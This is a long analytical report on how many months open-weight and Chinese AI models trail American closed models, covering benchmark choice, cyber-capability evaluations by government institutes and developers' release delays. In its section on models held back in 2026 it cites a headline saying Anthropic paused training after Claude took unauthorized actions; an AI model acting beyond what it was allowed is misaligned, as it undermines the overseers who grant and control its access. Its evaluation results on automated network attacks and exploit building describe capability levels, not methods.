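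But private tests can overstate how far open-weight models trail. To keep their questions secret, several testers avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use other companies that host the model and promise not to store data. These hosts sometimes run the model with subtle faults that lower its score.

Bad hosting seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The private lag is about four months longer than the public one. At the frontier's usual speed, that is almost five ECI points, nearly as much as the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. A fault that large should be fairly easy to notice when testers try the same model on several hosts. A smaller fault could still explain part of the difference. One that lowered a model's score by two points would add about seven weeks to the lag.

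Some of the private benchmarks also aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, and the tests behind ARC-AGI have passed through closed developers' own services. This may have helped closed models cross the thresholds earlier, which would also exaggerate the lag measured on private benchmarks. For each of WeirdML, SimpleBench (a test of common-sense reasoning) and METR's time horizons, by contrast, a single tester ran every model the same way.

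The public results have the opposite weakness, because many scores on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, come from the models' own developers, who chose the settings. The two sets of benchmarks share no questions but show much the same rise since DeepSeek-R1, which is some evidence that the rise is real.

The private and public benchmarks may differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning is the category with the longest lag. Open-weight models might do badly on these tests because nobody could train on the questions, or because the models are weaker at unfamiliar problems. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write secret questions of the same kind and difficulty as a public benchmark's, then compare how far open-weight models trail on each set.

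The right lag to use in a race model depends on which capability developers are racing towards. The shorter lag is more relevant if a dangerous capability resembles tasks that everyone already trains on, such as ordinary programming. If the capability involves solving problems unlike any in the training data, as original research does, eight to ten months is the safer estimate.

### Cyberattacks

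Governments pay particular attention to the gap in hacking ability, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users after publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

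The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice work to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The lag was longer on long simulated attacks. In one, a model has to break into a company network and work through 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking.

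This pattern would make sense if open-weight models had the individual skills but were worse at combining them over a long task. AISI cannot tell whether that is the reason, since a model may also stall because it lacks the skill for one step. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them.

The lag could have fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 even if the gap in ability stayed the same. The midpoints of those ranges are 8 and 5.5 months, and if progress in hacking sped up by about 45 percent, a gap that used to take 8 months to cover would take 5.5. AISI saw rapid progress up to February 2026 but doesn't estimate a rate.

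The American government's tests of GLM-5.2, run by CAISI, agree closely with the British ones. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It judged overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. Hacking therefore seems to have been one of GLM-5.2's stronger areas. CAISI still found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which had improved sharply since February.

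Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that appeared in April, before GLM-5.2, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months for the lag could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make similar jumps.

By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete working attacks without human help. The first model able to do this was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. The researchers published their report through Anthropic, which sells closed models and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected the ability to spread. The finding shows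 only that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability, and the model could still be much less reliable at using it.

The lag appears somewhat longer on Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as high as the best closed model had six to seven months earlier.

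Epoch's figures put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking, which is close to the six-month estimate of their general lag. Comparing the hacking lag with the four-month general estimate, which uses the lenient rule, makes open-weight models seem weaker at hacking than in general, the opposite of CAISI's result. The two organisations also tested different models, and Epoch tested its model after the closed frontier had jumped.

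### Spatial reasoning

Spatial reasoning is a useful comparison because it has little to do with programming, which developers train for intensively. *AI has improved significantly at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly*, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, describes a test using 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

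Scores on this benchmark rise so fast that a seven-month lag means a large difference in ability. If scores had risen steadily, the leader would have gained about 36 percentage points in that time. Someone choosing a model for this work would see a wide gap between the best open and closed models, even though the lag in months is close to the lags for hacking and general ability.

### Cheaper models and home computers

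An open-weight model often costs much less to run than the closed model that first reached the same level. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, using the developers' listed prices. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 1/45 as much. In another pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker or small company with a fixed budget may therefore be able to use a capability far more once open-weight models have it, although prices vary between hosts.

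Strong capabilities reach home computers later than they reach open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 500 gigabytes, while one of the best consumer graphics cards of 2025 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Home users have to wait until developers can fit the same ability into a much smaller model.

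In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. At the time, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by about three months on average, so models small enough for home use took up to nine months longer to catch up.

This longer lag matters for some kinds of misuse, because someone running a model on a home computer doesn't need a hosting company and leaves no record with one. It matters much less in a race between developers, because a rival company with a data centre doesn't have to wait for a smaller version.

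### Are open models closing in?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the AI and chip research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new period of AI development. They distinguish three periods, which are early scaling, reasoning models and the current period of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. They tested each period's models on four benchmarks typical of that period and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model.

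In the first period, open-weight models took nearly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did in July 2024. In the second, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The last of these results agrees with CAISI's, which came from a different set of tests.

Using new benchmarks for each period avoids comparing models on tests that have become too easy. But it leaves only three periods from which to draw a trend, and the catch-up time for the middle one is disputed. Cloutier and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview and that an updated version closed the gap in May 2025. In the threshold study, however, the original R1 had already caught up on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, but not on WeirdML. If the middle figure were 4.3 months,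 catch-up times would fall from 17 months to 4.3 and then rise to about five or six, so they would no longer halve.

The trend also depends on the choice of benchmarks in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months.

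According to Raschka, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on the Progress Index on the day the line was supposed to reach zero. Dborin used a different index, but a three-month gap makes it hard to believe that open-weight models had caught up in general, so the flat average was a better guide than the line.

Some newer evidence also suggests the gap is narrowing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of five ECI points on 1 September, compared with six or more on Epoch's scores during the spring. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also fitted trends to METR's time horizons. It put open-weight models 4.4 months behind and found that the length of task they can do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

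If both speeds continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. However, METR's own estimate in November was that time horizons at the frontier double every 3.6 months, and at that speed the lead of closed models would grow slightly. The forecast depends on the difference between the two growth rates, and the rate for closed models is too uncertain to tell whether the gap is shrinking or growing.

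Part of the case that open-weight models are weaker than their scores suggest comes from their users. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) reports that open-weight models handle long inputs less well than closed ones and that users have to restart their work with them more often. Lambert expects them to struggle as developers move into fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data are harder to obtain than computer code. But those fields have few good tests, so there is still little evidence for this prediction.

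Even analysts who think open-weight models are catching up see some of this weakness. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they write that SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic provides around its model. A test of the model alone would not measure that part of the advantage, and a rival could not copy it by training on the model's answers.

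High scores don't always translate into everyday use for closed models either. Lambert gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which did extremely well on benchmarks but hardly featured in the agent tools people were using. Lambert also considers Chinese models genuinely strong, and rejects the idea that their developers keep up only by tuning them to the tests.

The fragility argument better supports adding a few months to the measured lag than dismissing it. Open-weight models trail by more on private benchmarks and long simulated attacks than in easier comparisons, but still by less than a year. The evidence that the lag is shrinking is weaker, because the direction of the trend depends on which benchmarks are used. A modeller could reasonably start with a lag of six months for general ability, test the results with eight to ten, and hold the lag constant unless there is a separate reason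 to expect a change.

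## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The gap between Chinese and American models does little to confirm the gap between open-weight and closed ones, because both come mostly from the same releases. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading American ones have been closed. When DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a stronger model, both gaps usually shrink on the same day. Epoch AI finds that the two gaps closely resemble each other and calls this "unsurprising" for that reason.

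Journalists sometimes report the gap between open-weight and closed models as the gap between Chinese and American ones. Mozilla's report on open-source AI put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented that result as a finding about China. Someone who reads both could easily mistake them for two independent estimates that agree.

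The exceptions have made little difference so far. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, but the model scored only 0.02 points higher on the ECI than an open-weight model Alibaba had released two months earlier. The two gaps would differ more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, or if an American company published the best open-weight model. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scored more than five points below Alibaba's open-weight model.

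### Seven months on average

According to Epoch AI, American developers built every frontier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags of four to 14 months. The seven-month figure is a daily average of the backward lag, and Epoch counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point.

The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. That one lag raises the average a lot.

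The one-point tolerance equals about 26 days of progress at the frontier's usual speed of 14 points a year. That's small next to seven months, but the tolerance can matter much more in a single comparison. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8 in Epoch's data, and Qwen3-Max scores 145.3. Under Epoch's rule, no Chinese model had matched o3 by December, eight months after its release. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, Qwen3-Max would have matched it in September, after five months. The 90 percent range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish a gap of 1 point from one of 1.5.

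Epoch estimates a lag of seven months for Chinese models but three months for open-weight models over almost the same period, which is odd if the two groups contain mostly the same models. American open-weight models explain part of the difference. In 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Some of the rest may come from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another, since a more lenient rule can shorten a lag by two months. The difference is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers are slower than open-weight developers in general.

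### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

The most detailed test of a Chinese model against American ones is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains to compare V4 Pro with several American models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the week before.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
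| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 ± 28. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (3^2.3). If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

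The percentages in the table look much closer than that because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the weaker model solves 90 percent of the easy half of a test and 2 percent of the hard half, for a total of 46 percent. If the stronger model has 12.5 times the odds on every task, it solves 99 percent of the easy half and 20 percent of the hard half, for a total of 60 percent, only 14 points higher.

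CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. This matches the eight-month gap between CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models.

The ± 28 barely affects this figure. If the American frontier gained 460 points in eight months, it gained about 58 points a month, so 28 points take about half a month. The frontier moved more slowly for part of that time, since GPT-5 must have scored around 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 six months later, a gain of about 33 points a month. Even at that rate, 28 points take less than a month.

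DeepSeek's technical report, which uses benchmarks DeepSeek chose, rates the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Changing the tests therefore moves the lag by six months, roughly twelve times the sampling error. The ± 28 covers only the precision of CAISI's measurements on its own set of tests, so a modeller who took it as the uncertainty in the American lead would be far too confident.

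Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 averages 76 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41 percent. On the other six, they average 92 and 88 percent. The three tests where DeepSeek did worst make up half of the total weight because CAISI weights its five domains equally. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are the only tests in their domains, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while PortBench counts for a tenth. DeepSeek's report didn't include any of these three tests.

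The weighting isn't necessarily wrong, because the three mathematics competitions can hardly distinguish between two models that both solve nearly every problem. But it means the eight-month lag is mostly a lag in hacking, rewriting programs in another language and solving unfamiliar puzzles. The lag is probably shorter for answering exam questions in science and mathematics.

CAISI's tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 already showed this pattern. The model scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025 by 93.1 percent to 91.8. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

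### Reasons to doubt CAISI, and the replies

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the government wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also carried out an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models. Some people in Beijing probably discounted the results.

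CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps the tasks secret, so nobody else can check them for mistakes or rerun the test. It also ran DeepSeek on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and statistically estimated its results on the rest.

But DeepSeek couldn't train on PortBench, because it was secret. CAISI also committed to all its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. And it reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, which is some evidence that it ran the model properly.

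These replies leave some doubts. An evaluator who fixes the tests in advance can't choose them by their results, but can still choose ones likely to produce a particular result. By May 2026, CAISI already knew that DeepSeek's earlier models had been furthest behind in software and hacking. In addition, GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so it would not reveal a fault that appeared only when the model used tools for hours.

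Still, CAISI doesn't appear to have skewed its tests to suit its government. ARC-AGI-2 comes from a private foundation and shows about the same gap as PortBench. In September 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month gap also falls within the eight to ten months that *How far behind are open models?* found on private benchmarks, though both evaluations included ARC-AGI-2.

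### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model six months behind overall, two months less than the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two evaluations used different tests, so the difference may not mean that China gained ground. The published results for GLM-5.2 omit ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that had counted most against DeepSeek, and include a new hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.

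The two Chinese models scored similarly on the eight benchmarks on which both were tested. GLM-5.2 scored higher on six, but its lead exceeded three percentage points only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39 percent to DeepSeek's estimated 32. On PortBench, it scored 42 percent to DeepSeek's 44. The shorter lag may be partly real, but differences this small are weak evidence for it.

Small choices in how a test is run also affect scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on those tests.

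Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its own model higher than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Both developers may have reported their scores honestly, because open-weight models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones.

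### What counts as matching

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model's hacking ability on the simulated company network where GLM-5.2 had stalled. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

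How far Kimi K3 trailed depends on how reliably a model must complete the attack. Kimi K3 completed it at least once, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview, which by AISI's account was the first model to do so, in April. But Kimi K3 did not yet succeed more than half the time, while the best closed models completed six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 had not closed that gap, so the length of the lag at this higher threshold was still unknown.

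Setting the bar at one success also makes the result depend on how many times the testers try. A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Testers who stopped at ten would probably report that the model had not matched the frontier, even though they would probably have reported a match after 50.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain this gap. The most serious result on the benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

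How reliable a model must be depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry without being noticed may need only a model that succeeds one time in ten, since seven attempts give a better than even chance of success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real network would usually have both. A developer that wants AI to do its research needs models that work most of the time, so for that purpose the average step is a better guide than the single success.

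When the institutes ran the joint test, Kimi K3's weights weren't out yet, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. They also switched off the safety filters around the American models. The results therefore compare what the models can do, which is what matters in a race between developers, but the public versions of the American models would have refused some of the work.

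### Claims that the gap has closed

Other measures made the American lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported a 2.7 percent difference between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard and called the gap "effectively closed". When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was "gone". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

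Axios relied heavily on Arena, a service that shows people two models' answers and asks which they prefer. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest American models, at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8. These results matter commercially because Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. But people's preference for the look of a web page doesn't show whether the model that built it could break into a network or run an experiment.

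Percentage gaps on such a leaderboard are also hard to interpret because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leader is rated 1500 and the follower is 2.7 percent lower, at about 1460, the usual chess formula implies that people would prefer the leader's answer 56 percent of the time. Adding 1000 points to every rating would not change how often people prefer the leader's answer, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* leaves out ratings of this kind because its method requires scores between zero and one.

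Percentage gaps on ordinary tests have a different problem. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company. It put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent. (China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper.)

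Such percentage gaps shrink towards zero as both countries' models approach the top score on a test, whether or not the follower is catching up. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90, so DeepSeek's score was about 6 percent lower. GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were 2.7 times DeepSeek's. On a harder test where the leader solved half the tasks, the same ratio of odds would give the follower 27 percent, a score 45 percent lower than the leader's.

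The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score is 4 percent behind GPT-5.5's on six benchmarks, 46 percent behind on the other three and 17 percent behind on all nine. A researcher could defend any of these figures as the gap between China and America in the spring of 2026.

### One model on two indices

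scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied the same methods to Kimi K3 on two indices. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the model was about a month and a half behind the American frontier. On the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the results available, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch's later score gives 4.4 months, so the preliminary estimate held up fairly well.

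The same disagreement had come up in the spring. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is under two months*, noted that Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index in April and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. But on the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day.

The indices differ because they measure different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index by scaling01's count, and scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That view seems fair, and it suggests Chinese models are closest to the frontier in the work most customers pay for.

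Moonshot's own benchmarks are skewed in the same way. Of the 35, 24 test vision or agent tasks, and none covers hacking, biology or the handling of very long inputs. They also include little advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12, but when Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The choice of index affects forecasts even more than it affects the current lag. When scaling01 extended the trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones on the Intelligence Index during 2027 but never did on the ECI. The ECI lines give a backward lag of about six months and a much longer forward lag. They project that Chinese models will reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forward lag is probably longer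 because Mythos Preview was a large jump and Chinese models were improving more slowly on this index. This forecast is fragile because it relies on a few models, but it estimates the lag that a leader thinking of slowing down needs to know.

Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, according to scaling01. This matters in a race because faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. A follower could therefore be months behind the leader overall and still have an equally good tool for speeding up its own research.

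### Evidence from the autumn

Results since September 2026 disagree in a similar way. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth of 215 models, but a rank doesn't show how long ago the leader released an equivalent model. Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index by early December.

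Epoch's October estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking also applies to China, because it describes a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. This is a prediction about chips and American countermeasures, and no Chinese model has yet shown a lag that long on the recent general indices.

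A modeller of a race between the two countries could therefore start with a six-month lag, the same as for open-weight models, and use eight months if the race depends on long or unfamiliar tasks. A lag of two months or less is a reasonable assumption only for the everyday work that the Intelligence Index and Arena mostly measure. The agreement between the two six-month estimates shouldn't make anyone more confident in either, because both would be wrong if the tests of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai's models were misleading.

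## Models that are not released

The lags so far are measured between release dates. But a developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside the company can test it, so a model of an AI race usually needs the gap between developers' internal models. Epoch AI warns that unreleased models bias its estimate, and it gives the direction of the bias but not the size.

### Correcting a measured lag

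Both sides wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Measured between finishing dates instead of release dates,

true lead = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Suppose a follower releases a model six months after the leader released an equally capable one. If the leader held its model for three months before release and the follower held its own for one, the leader finished three months before its release date and the follower finished five months after that date, so the true lead was eight months. If both held their models for three months, the delays cancel and the true lead was six months, the same as the gap between releases.

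The leader's delay in this formula is the delay for the model that the follower has matched. If the leader has since started holding its newest models for longer, the correction doesn't change until the follower matches one of them.

It is harder to say when a model is finished. For a race, the most useful date is probably the day the developer's own researchers start using it, which can be some time after training ends. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of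 60 to 90 days.

Lifland's group predicts that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. So if a leader holds a model for six weeks but doesn't let its researchers use it for the first two, it gains only about four weeks of research from the model.

### What American developers held back in 2026

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing the model publicly. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic found the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to a group of organisations that could use it to fix their code. The group included Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, so some of Anthropic's rivals had access to Mythos Preview, though only for defensive use.

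Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 is for selected partners. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 45.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who tracked only Anthropic's generally available models would date this jump to June, two months after Anthropic announced a model of similar ability.

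According to Lawfare, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models three days after the release, and they did not return until 1 July. *AI #173*, a newsletter written on the seventh day of the withdrawal, put the chance of a return by that date at slightly under 50%. Modellers could hardly have predicted how long the delay would last. A database that dates models by their first release would not show the 19 days when customers could not use either model.

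Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving some models to selected partners first. Such a model has two release dates, and measuring from the later one shortens any follower's measured lag by the length of the limited phase.

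In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. The pause has no end date, so nobody can yet say how much delay it will add. It is easy to confuse with a separate six-week delay, which CyberScoop says applies to a model's release but Nolan says applies to training the next model. The distinction matters because a training delay reduces the leader's lead, while a release pause only hides part of it.

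### How long models wait

Developers seldom say when they finished a model, so most of the known intervals only set limits on the delay.

| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining to release | About 7 months |
| o1 | First evidence of the project to release | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement to release | 117 days |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers' first access to release | 4 weeks |
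| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use to announcement | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use to release of Fable 5 | 105 days |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both figures probably overstate the delay, because GPT-4 still needed work after pretraining, and the ten months for o1 are counted from the first signs of an internal project called Q*, when OpenAI may have been far from a finished model.

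The time outside testers get with a model before release gives a lower limit instead. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects these periods, including the four weeks for GPT-5. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. OpenAI's delay could therefore have been anything from nine days to ten months.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic deployed an early version internally on 24 February. But Anthropic held the model back because it considered it unusually dangerous, and may have improved it between February and April. For an ordinary model, four weeks is a better starting assumption for the gap between internal deployment and release, though even that is a minimum.

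### What followers hold back

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the delay was 12 days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares several such releases. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced, while OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model.

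The study recommends recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins, when its weights are published and when particular users can run it. These dates would help show who can misuse a model and when. But calculating the true lead also requires a fifth date, when the developer finished the model or began using it. Without it, a modeller has to assume how long the follower waited before release. A Chinese developer probably has good reason to keep that delay short, since a strong release shows customers and investors that the company is catching up.

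A follower can also keep its weights private while selling access to the model. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba did this with Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and claimed that the model rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Qwen4-Max therefore counts towards the Chinese gap but not the open-weight gap. If Alibaba's claim is right, China has caught up more than the open-weight figures show.

Alibaba's earlier private models made much less difference. When Qwen 3.6 Plus appeared on 31 March, it scored only 0.9 points above the best open-weight model on Epoch's index. Three weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored higher than both.

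### The same ability with different lags

A change in release policy can move the measured gap even if neither side becomes more or less capable. Suppose the follower always finishes a model seven months after the leader finishes an equally capable one, and both release their models a month after finishing them. The measured lag is seven months. If the leader starts waiting four months to release, the lag falls to four, and the follower seems to be catching up quickly. If instead only the follower starts waiting four months, the lag rises to ten.

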